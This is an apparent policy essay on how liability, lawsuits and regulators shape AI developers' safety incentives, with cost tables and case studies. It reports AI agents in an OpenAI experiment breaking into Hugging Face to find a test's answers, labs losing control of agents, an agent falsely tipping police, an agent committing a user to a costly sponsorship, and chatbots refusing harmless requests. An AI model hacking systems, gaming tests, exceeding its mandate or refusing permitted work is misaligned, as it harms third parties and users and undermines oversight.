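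Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At the auction in early December, a buyer bid a little over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash. Together, the two bids equal about 5% of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023.

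Character.AI's founders did far better. They left for Google in August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit, as part of a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion, about fifty times the auction bids. Much of that money went to the founders and early investors, and the settlement and the bankruptcy came too late to cost them much of it.

Officials are affecting what Character.AI can sell even in bankruptcy. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened in the case, and on 20 November they questioned where the assets for sale had come from. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to halt the sale of the models and data until the court knows whether the company had the right to use its training data. Under the winning bid, the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court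 is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### The price of a copied book

Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025. Under terms disclosed that September, it would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

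Anthropic paid so much because, unlike other victims, the copyright owner of a registered book doesn't have to prove any loss. A court can award at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so Anthropic faced damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. That range is too wide to budget for, but even the minimum is a lot of money. Equifax, whose victims had to show what they had lost, paid less than $5 for each person whose data it exposed.

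The threat of a lawsuit changed Anthropic's behavior before anyone sued it. Alsup's ruling says the company had become reluctant, for legal reasons, to train on pirated books. In early 2024, it hired a former Google executive to find books it could use lawfully, then spent many millions of dollars buying printed copies, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta over similar copying, so Anthropic's lawyers could roughly foresee the claims it would face.

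Anthropic changed the practice because it expected to have to pay for it, as the accident model predicts. No regulator was demanding the change, and customers had no obvious way to tell one set of training data from another. The correction was incomplete because Anthropic kept the pirated files, and that library led to the settlement. The settlement did not slow the company down either. At $1.5 billion, it was 0.8% of the $183 billion valuation that Anthropic had announced three days before the settlement figure became public. VandeHei and Allen report that music publishers and news organisations now want money from Anthropic too.

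### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), roughly 700 AI agents from an OpenAI experiment attacked the platform for about two and a half days in July 2026. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them, and they got into five customer datasets.

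OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It shut down and locked away the research prototype involved, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). The coalition also urged the company to stop such tests until it could show they were safe. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. Two days later, OpenAI published a report and said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

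OpenAI announced these changes almost three months before California sued on 16 November, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, although OpenAI could presumably foresee one. OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own to act, because its agents had compromised parts of its research systems on the way to Hugging Face. That part of the harm fell on OpenAI itself, so it was not an externality.

California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the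 company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The amount OpenAI might owe depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI took in that much every 16 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $13 billion. If the court instead counted one violation for each Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safety, and there were 5 million of them, the penalties would total $25 billion. New Mexico's case against Meta, with its 43 million violations, makes the second method seem less far-fetched than it once did.

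California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it challenges, but an internal experiment doesn't earn any. The more serious threat is a court order to change how the company tests its models. California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, and a judge who agreed could order OpenAI to stop. Neither the penalties nor the order would depend on what Hugging Face lost.

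The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that Anthropic warned the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and fines the company if it breaks that order, which is how it collected $5 billion from Facebook.

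| Case | Sum | For comparison | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families v. Character.AI and Google | Undisclosed | Bids for Character.AI's assets: $52 million | Settled in early 2026 |
| Raine and other suits over suicides and mental illness v. OpenAI | Not set | OpenAI's valuation in October 2025: $500 billion | More than 20 suits of all kinds pending against OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Authors v. Anthropic | $1.5 billion | 0.8% of Anthropic's valuation at the time | Final approval in July 2026 |
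| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Possibly billions | OpenAI's revenue in 2025: about $13 billion | Filed on 1 June 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | $400,000 if the court counts 80 incidents | 16 minutes of OpenAI's revenue | Filed on 16 November 2026 |
| FTC investigations | None so far | Facebook's fine in 2019: $5 billion | Demands for testimony in October 2026 |

Ordinary awards wouldn't threaten the survival of the larger companies, but they could still make precautions worth buying. Suppose OpenAI lost 20 cases over deaths and paid $42.6 million in each, the amount the Florida jury awarded against Tesla before punitive damages. The total would be $852 million, which is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 but about 6.5% of a year's revenue. A safety team that prevented a few such deaths a year would easily pay for itself.

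### How much of the credit belongs to damages?

Lawsuits attract press coverage, so developers usually face the prospect of damages and bad publicity together. The scandal over Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was mostly an exception. Around the start of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, began using Grok to produce sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. California opened its own on 14 January 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, 2026). At about the same time, X said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

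All of this took a few weeks, and no court had awarded the victims anything by then. Very bad press and governments' power to block the product were enough to bring it about. This pressure may have come too late for the women concerned, since nobody can fully remove an image from the internet, but a damages award would have come even later.

Anthropic, by contrast, switched to buying books mainly because of expected liability. The law had set a minimum price for copying, the company knew exactly what it had copied, and other developers were already in court. Teenagers' families had none of these advantages. They had to argue about what caused a death, and the law hadn't yet settled whether a chatbot was a product.

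In the chatbot cases, pressure from the press and regulators probably changed developers' behavior more than the prospect of paying damages did. The dates alone can't prove this, because much of what the press and regulators were reacting to came from the lawsuits.

The Raines' complaint quoted their son's conversations with ChatGPT at length, and newspapers reprinted them the same day. Without a right to sue, the family would have had fewer ways to make that evidence public.

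The speed of the changes also fits the theory of liability better than it first appears. Punitive damages depend largely on whether a company knew of a danger and carried on, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Once a family has sued, the company can no longer plead ignorance, so the next similar death could cost it far more than the first. A developer that cared only about damages would therefore also act soon after the first lawsuit. (This makes a company's own warnings risky to write down, a problem for "Could visible costs lead developers to the wrong precautions?")

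### Five days for Waymo

Waymo lost its freeway access in California within five days of an incident with the highway patrol, without a lawsuit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

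The cost of the freeway pause is probably modest, because Waymo's cars kept working on city streets. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If a tenth of them normally used a freeway and each brought in $20, the pause would cost about $1 million a week. But the loss begins at once and lasts until the engineers satisfy the regulator or the company. It also shows up in the figures of the team that runs the service, unlike a payment from a central legal budget.

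An agency that acts within days can't wait to find out how much harm a company does overall. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the freeway ban leads some Waymo passengers to drive themselves instead, it could cause more injuries than it prevents. A court awarding damages for actual injuries wouldn't have charged Waymo anything for the November incidents.

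California took 118 days to sue OpenAI after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the case could last for years. The state had given Waymo a permit, which it could restrict without going to court. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to train or test a model. The attorney general therefore has to persuade a judge to restrict OpenAI's experiments.

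## Could visible costs lead developers to the wrong precautions?

The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, bases much of its case on what OpenAI already knew. It calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI would have learned most of this from its own tests and incident records, so a developer can save money by leaving less evidence, even if it causes just as much harm.

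### When it pays not to know

Product liability cases often depend on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it. The AI companies that warn most honestly about their models therefore give plaintiffs the best evidence, and VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. Test results and incident reports would probably hurt a company more in court than a chief executive's speech about risk, because they describe a particular failure.

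Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that does $20 million of harm a year, and victims recover only a fifth of that. Fixing the flaw would cost $10 million a year. The developer suspects the flaw exists, and a $1 million study would confirm it. If the developer left the flaw alone after the study, punitive damages would multiply its payments by five.

| Developer's choice | Cost to the developer in the first year | Harm to users |
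|---|---|---|
| Don't do the study | $4 million | $20 million |
| Do the study, leave the flaw | $1 million + $20 million = $21 million | $20 million |
| Do the study, fix the flaw | $1 million + $10 million = $11 million | None |

The study and the fix are worth paying for, but the developer saves $7 million by skipping the study. Five is the right multiple here, but it applies only to a developer that has done the study. If courts also applied it to a developer that should have found the flaw, skipping the study would cost $20 million, so the developer would do the study and fix the flaw.

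Courts often ask what a company should have known. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Companies therefore can't safely rely on ignorance as a defence, but a court will struggle to determine what a study would have found if nobody did one.

### Investigations without reports

The best evidence that companies avoid written findings comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches.

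In an American lawsuit, each side must normally give the other its relevant documents. But *legal privilege* lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for an expected lawsuit. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves so they can argue that the findings are part of their legal work.

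This doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach, and many lawyers responded by having investigators put less in writing. All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had gone from having reports in about 75% of cases to at most 25%. More recent rulings have made breach documents harder to protect, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, so lawyers have even more reason to avoid creating them.

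Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine fixes and the company makes three, a victim of the next breach can point to the other six. But without the list, staff can't check their progress a year later, and the IT department struggles to get a bigger budget. Several lawyers were also least likely to ask for a report when a company's security had been very poor, even though such a company has the most to learn from one.

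The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, describes three cases in which courts upheld privilege. In each, the consultants working for the lawyers had not shared their work with the company's incident response team. The companies could more easily keep the findings from the court because the people making the repairs had not seen them.

The interviews don't show how common these practices are, and many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Most interviewees doubted that legal risk stops companies from testing their security *before* a breach, because the benefits of finding a weakness are so large. But some lawyers tone down the results, and one told investigators to leave a terrible assessment in draft form. For AI, this suggests developers will keep testing their models but write about the results more cautiously.

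### Meta's researchers

Meta is a closer parallel to AI because its researchers were studying harm from the company's own product. In October 2025, a judge on the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four documents in which the researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers. According to *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lawyers advised them to remove findings on teenagers' vulnerability that government investigators could use. The lawyers also tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk of lawsuits.

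The judge refused to let Meta withhold the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

Business groups asked an appeals court to reverse the ruling. They argued in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) that the ruling threatened the privilege for ordinary advice on avoiding lawsuits. The court declined in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports. In January 2026, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta research documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta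 Docs In Discovery Row*).

Evidence from later trials suggests that legal caution also affected what Meta's managers saw. MLex (2026) describes an internal chat from 2023 in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical safety information meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. A former engineering director told another jury that Meta had restricted the findings of a large study showing harms to young users, even inside the company (Dinzeo, 2026).

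Meta hired social scientists to study its effects on users more than a decade before it lost two trials in March 2026. Its internal research helped the plaintiffs win both, as Vanian (2026) explains in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*. One was the $6 million addiction case. In the other, a New Mexico jury's verdict led to $375 million in penalties over child safety, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Eberly suggests in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that legal risk may make some AI companies less willing to fund this kind of internal research.

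That is still a prediction, and the evidence from AI developers' behavior so far is mixed. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Anthropic itself disclosed the false tip its agent sent to the police, along with other incidents. California accuses OpenAI of not disclosing most of its incidents, but the company could have had other reasons, such as embarrassment or security.

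### Rewarding candour

Failing to document problems also carries legal risks. A developer accused of negligence needs records to prove that it was careful, and VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue that they warned people often and worked hard to limit harm. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information. These are good reasons for a company to record the problems it fixed, but much weaker reasons to record the ones it left alone.

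The law can require records instead of relying on companies to volunteer them. The EU presumes that a product is defective when a company withholds evidence. This presumption would do more good if it also applied when a company had not run and recorded the tests that any careful developer would have.

Compulsory reports can still leave a lot out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared the risk reports that Meta and TikTok published under EU law with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found a consistent gap between them. The comparison was possible only because of the lawsuits, so although liability encourages companies to hide evidence, it also brings some of that evidence to light.

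Schwarcz and colleagues propose letting a company investigate a breach in confidence, whether or not it uses lawyers, but requiring it to disclose specified technical evidence. American aviation law makes a similar distinction. Victims of a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collected.

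An AI developer might have to hand over the logs of what its agents did, while its engineers' discussion of causes and remedies stayed confidential. Victims would get the facts they need to trace the harm, and engineers could speculate freely about what went wrong. The law would have to define "facts" broadly, or developers would withhold awkward records by labeling them as discussion.

### Passing the bill to someone else

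A developer can also reduce its liability by contract. In an *indemnity*, a deployer promises to reimburse the developer for damages from the deployer's use of the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) claims that AI developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can barely test or repair the model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, and its short summary cites no contracts.

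In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all promised to protect some business customers against copyright claims over their AI systems' output. These customers knew about the risk and could ask for protection, but people whom a model might injure have no part in the negotiations.

How much an indemnity weakens the developer's incentive depends on whether the deployer can pay. If a travel agency with $2 million in assets has promised to cover all damages, the developer can recover all of a $1 million claim but only $2 million of a $50 million claim, so it still has nearly the full incentive to prevent the larger harm.

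The institute's model bill would void such indemnities, but it applies only to catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. A small deployer's promise to indemnify the developer is almost worthless then, so the ban would matter mainly for large deployers. For everyday harms, a better rule would void indemnities for failures that only the developer could have prevented. Deployers would still pay for their own mistakes, such as giving an agent access to files it didn't need.

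A user's contract may waive the right to sue or require private arbitration of any dispute, but neither clause can bind a stranger who never signed it. Arbitration can still lead to payment, but it usually leaves no public complaint for reporters and other victims to read. Much of the effect of the Raines' complaint against OpenAI came from reporters and other victims reading it. The model bill would forbid both kinds of clause.

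### Fewer small accidents, the same large risk

Some precautions prevent the accidents a developer pays for without removing their cause. Imagine a flaw that makes AI agents exceed their instructions. It causes 20 small accidents a year, each costing the developer $500,000. The flaw also carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, which the developer ignores. The developer can either repair the flaw or add a filter that catches the usual kinds of misbehaviour.

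| Choice | Cost of the work | Damages for small accidents | Total cost to the developer | Expected yearly harm from a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Add the filter | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | $100 million |
| Repair the flaw | $8 million | $0 | $8 million | $0 |

The developer would repair the flaw if it had no filter, because the repair costs less than paying for the small accidents. But it saves $5 million by using the filter and leaving the flaw in place. Outsiders then see two accidents a year instead of twenty and may conclude that the agents have become safe. The filter prevents small accidents that would have served as a warning to insurers, regulators and the developer's own engineers.

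Preventing 18 accidents is still worthwhile, and a filter that also blocked the disaster would be well worth its cost. The worry applies when the disaster would happen in unusual circumstances that the filter wasn't designed for.

There is no good evidence that liability has led an AI developer to make this choice, but it is technically possible. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases and deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. Developers can have sound reasons for doing this, since safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. But it means a developer can make a model safer for customers without making the underlying model any safer.

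A duty to report near misses would help if it covered failures that a filter caught as well as those that hurt someone. Weil proposes charging the most for small accidents closely linked to a larger risk (see "Can a future catastrophe be charged for today?").

### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty can make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

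| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8 | 10 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16 | 9 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine ended | 19 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine made her time seem like something they could buy. Or they may have worried that the centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child, and then concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Both explanations are consistent with lateness staying high after the fine ended.

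The fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. People seem most likely to treat a penalty as a price when it is fixed, costs less than they gain by paying it, and appears to settle the matter.

In the accident model, treating a penalty as a price is fine as long as the price equals the harm. The danger arises when the penalty is too low and also replaces the guilt or fear that used to restrain people.

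The experiment involved parents in one city, and nobody has shown a fine having this effect on an AI developer. But if the court in the California case counted each incident only once, other developers might stop worrying about a multibillion-dollar penalty and budget $5,000 for each escaped agent. Penalties that rise with each repeated failure would help, as would keeping the power to halt an activity. California's fine for Cruise was small, but the company had already lost its permits, so nobody could have mistaken the fine for the full penalty.

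### Too much caution

Liability can also make a developer withhold a useful service. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicines are worth $50 million a year to its users and do them $10 million of harm, while the developer earns $5 million from the answers. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $5 million a year by answering, so it blocks the questions and its users are $40 million worse off.

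The developer could avoid this by charging more, but users may not know which answers will be valuable, and a rival may offer them for free. The law adds to the imbalance because a user injured by a bad answer may be able to sue, while a user refused an answer they needed almost certainly can't.

Military doctors ordered more tests when patients could sue, with no measurable benefit, and DuPont stopped supplying makers of useful implants. The evidence for AI is thinner. Chatbots refuse harmless requests, but clumsy safety training and fear of bad publicity can cause that as well as fear of lawsuits. Character.AI is a clearer case, because it ended open-ended chat for minors under legal and political pressure. The change presumably protected some teenagers and deprived others of something they valued, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

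One remedy is a negligence rule that compares the chatbot with a careful pharmacist, so that the developer doesn't pay for every mistake. Another is Weil's combination of strict liability and a subsidy, which here would be for the chatbot's answers.

Developers can also face lawsuits for coordinating on precautions. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers. A company that delays a model on its own doesn't run this risk, but it may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. Agreeing to wait together would solve that problem, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Congress could let a regulator approve a joint delay in advance, after checking that its purpose was safety and not higher prices.

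## Which long-run and diffuse harms never reach the developer as a cost?

A developer can keep its bills down by hiding evidence, but many harms would cost it nothing even if it published everything it knew. Before a harm turns into a payment, somebody has to:

1. notice it;
2. trace it to a particular developer;
3. have a loss that courts recognise;
4. sue before the time limit runs out;
5. find suing worth the money and trouble;
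6. reach the defendant, which may be in another country.

If 70% of harms get past each of the six steps, only about 12% (0.7⁶) get past all of them. Charges for those harms would have to be multiplied by about 8.5 to make up for the ones that escape payment. But if a kind of harm never gets past one of the steps, no multiplier helps, because there is no case in which to charge the developer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. It adds that nobody yet knows how well existing liability law will work for AI.

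### Where harms drop out

Unlike someone in a car crash, a job applicant rejected by a faulty AI screening tool can't tell that it harmed her, so she has no reason to call a lawyer.

Tracing harm gets harder as AI systems do more by themselves. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The man had given a loose instruction, and a company had built an agent that could make promises on his behalf, but neither could have predicted this step. This is a problem for negligence law, which usually requires harm to be foreseeable. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but a court still has to divide the responsibility.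 Yao suggests using the agent's log to find the point where it departed from its instructions. This should work well for one agent's actions over one night, but not for a harm that builds up over millions of conversations with several companies' models.

Courts are wary of purely financial losses mainly because they can't see where the claims would end. A ship that hits a bridge owes the bridge's owner for the repairs, but usually owes nothing to the shops across the river that lose a week's customers. Each shop has suppliers, and each supplier has employees. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An AI agent that crashed a cloud provider might cost thousands of online shops a day's sales, and the agent's developer might owe money only to the provider. (Some of those sales would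 go to rival shops, so society would lose less than the affected shops did.)

To have *standing* in American federal courts, plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury, which many victims of data breaches couldn't do. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI cases in those courts, concludes that they see only part of the risk from AI, because a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone identifiable rarely leads to a lawsuit. Legislators may favour identifiable victims too. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) compares how AI policy documents from North Carolina treat different harms. A person who appears in a fake sexual image can sue for damages and have the image destroyed. One document warns that AI could compromise decisions about who qualifies for benefits, but it names no victim or wrongdoer.

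Time limits on lawsuits can also keep developers from paying for harms that appear late. Most American states give an injured person two or three years to sue, often starting when they discover the injury or should have discovered it. Some laws add a second deadline that runs from the sale of the product, regardless of what the victim knew, such as the 18-year limit for small aircraft. The European Union's new product liability directive sets this deadline at 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

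An otherwise valid claim can fail because the harmed person and the developer are in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing OpenAI for defamation but didn't go ahead. A court would first have had to decide whether it could hear the case and which country's law applied. Even if he had won in Australia, he might not have collected any money, because American courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that conflict with American protections for speech.

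Tran's harder example is a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. Patients who get bad advice can sue the local company, but whether they can also sue the developer is unsettled. The EU avoids part of this problem by letting people harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

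### When jurors blame the machine

A victim whose case reaches a jury may still lose money if the jurors blame the AI system. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't pay, so any fault the jurors would have assigned to it has to go to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on who receives that fault.

They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors online. Each judged two of four invented accidents, which included a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's files. The experiment had three stages:

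1. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it, and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained how courts turn fault into money, showed a running calculation of who would pay what, and asked for a final answer.

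In the first stage, 36% of participants assigned the AI system some of the fault in at least one accident, giving 97 such verdicts in total. In 71 of these (73%), the victim's or the user's share of the fault rose noticeably in the second stage, so the AI system's share did not simply pass to the deployer.

The table shows what this could mean for three participants who judged the same accident, a leaked manuscript. All three initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The last column assumes an injury worth $100,000 and a rule that each defendant pays only its own share.

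| What happened to the AI system's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| The victim and user took all of it and more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The 73% includes people like the second participant, who may only have been making the numbers add up to 100. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. This is the safer figure, because the 73% depends on the assumption that the deployer should be responsible for everything its AI does, as an employer is for an employee. That position is reasonable, but Nguyen and colleagues use it as a benchmark without committing to it.

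Real jurors also argue with one another and listen to lawyers. A plaintiff's lawyer would surely tell them that the machine's mistakes are the company's mistakes, which might remove much of the effect. (The company's lawyer would be just as keen to talk about the user.)

Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability*, under which the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them that was at fault. A deployer would gain little if a juror moved blame to a user with no money. In the third stage, knowing about rules of this kind rarely moved participants across the threshold that determined who paid, which suggests that jurors wouldn't abuse this rule by inventing fault in rich companies. But the proposal wouldn't help in the 23 verdicts where blame moved only to the victim, and it makes careful deployers worry about careless customers.

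### Four dollars each

Suppose an AI shopping agent wrongly adds $4 to the bills of 50 million people. The harm is $200 million, and everyone knows who caused it. But no sensible person would sue over $4, because the filing fee alone would be many times larger. If each victim had to sue alone, the developer would pay nothing.

In a *class action*, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. An American court must first agree that the questions the victims share outweigh their differences. This is easy to show when everyone lost the same $4 in the same way. But *Visible to the Court* notes that class actions are difficult to bring for people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly, because each has a different history. A contract that requires private arbitration usually rules out class actions too, which leaves no practical way to recover a $4 loss.

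Victims may not get the money even when their lawsuit succeeds. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 American settlements. Where people had to file a claim, 9% of those who received a notice did so in the median settlement. The average weighted by the number of notices was 4%, and notice campaigns that relied mainly on email averaged about 3%.

The amount the developer pays depends more on what happens to unclaimed money than on how many victims file claims. The table applies the 4% rate to the shopping agent.

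| How the case is brought | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim sues alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Class settlement in which the developer keeps unclaimed money | $8 million, plus legal fees | $4 each for 2 million people |
| Class settlement with a fixed fund of $200 million | $200 million | $70 each for 2 million people, if costs take 30% |
| State lawsuit with a penalty of $10 per violation | $500 million | Nothing, unless the state shares it |

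The fixed fund compensates people poorly, since 48 million of them get nothing. But it gives the developer the right incentive, because a company deciding whether to test its shopping agent cares about the total it would pay, not who receives the money.

A British case ended much like this example. In 2016, Walter Merricks sued Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 44 million people, arguing that its fees to shops had raised prices. Early rulings cut the claim's value by 95%, and the case settled in 2024 for £200 million, or about £4.50 each. According to Monckton Chambers' *Merricks’ Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026), experts told the tribunal that hardly anyone would bother to claim £4.50. The tribunal therefore approved payments of £45 to £70, assuming that perhaps 5% of people would come forward. The investor that paid for the lawsuit gets £68 million. The Law Gazette reported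 in the summer of 2026 that payments to the public could begin later that year, a decade after the case started.

(The FTC found no link between the size of a payment and the share of people claiming it, which seems to contradict the experts. But half of its settlements offered a typical payment of $69 or more, so they are weak evidence about £4.50.)

Mastercard paid little more than 1% of the original claim. That doesn't prove it avoided paying for harm it caused, because the tribunal later decided in related cases that nobody had shown most shops passed the fees on to customers. But the case shows how much of a diffuse claim can be lost when the harm has to be traced to the victims, even when they have good lawyers and £45 million to spend.

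Google's recent privacy case raises a different problem, which is that nobody knows how much users lose when their phones are secretly tracked. A San Francisco jury found that the company had collected data from people who had switched tracking off, and awarded $425.7 million, or about $4 for each of 98 million phones. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for more than $30 billion, based on what Google earned from the data, according to Fortune's *Google hit with $425.7 million verdict for spying on users’ smartphones* (2025). The judge later upheld the verdict but refused to make Google hand over its profits, Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026) reports. Google, which promised to appeal, takes in $425.7 million about every nine hours. If each user did lose $4, the award was right however much Google made, but the jury had to choose an amount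 without knowing the loss.

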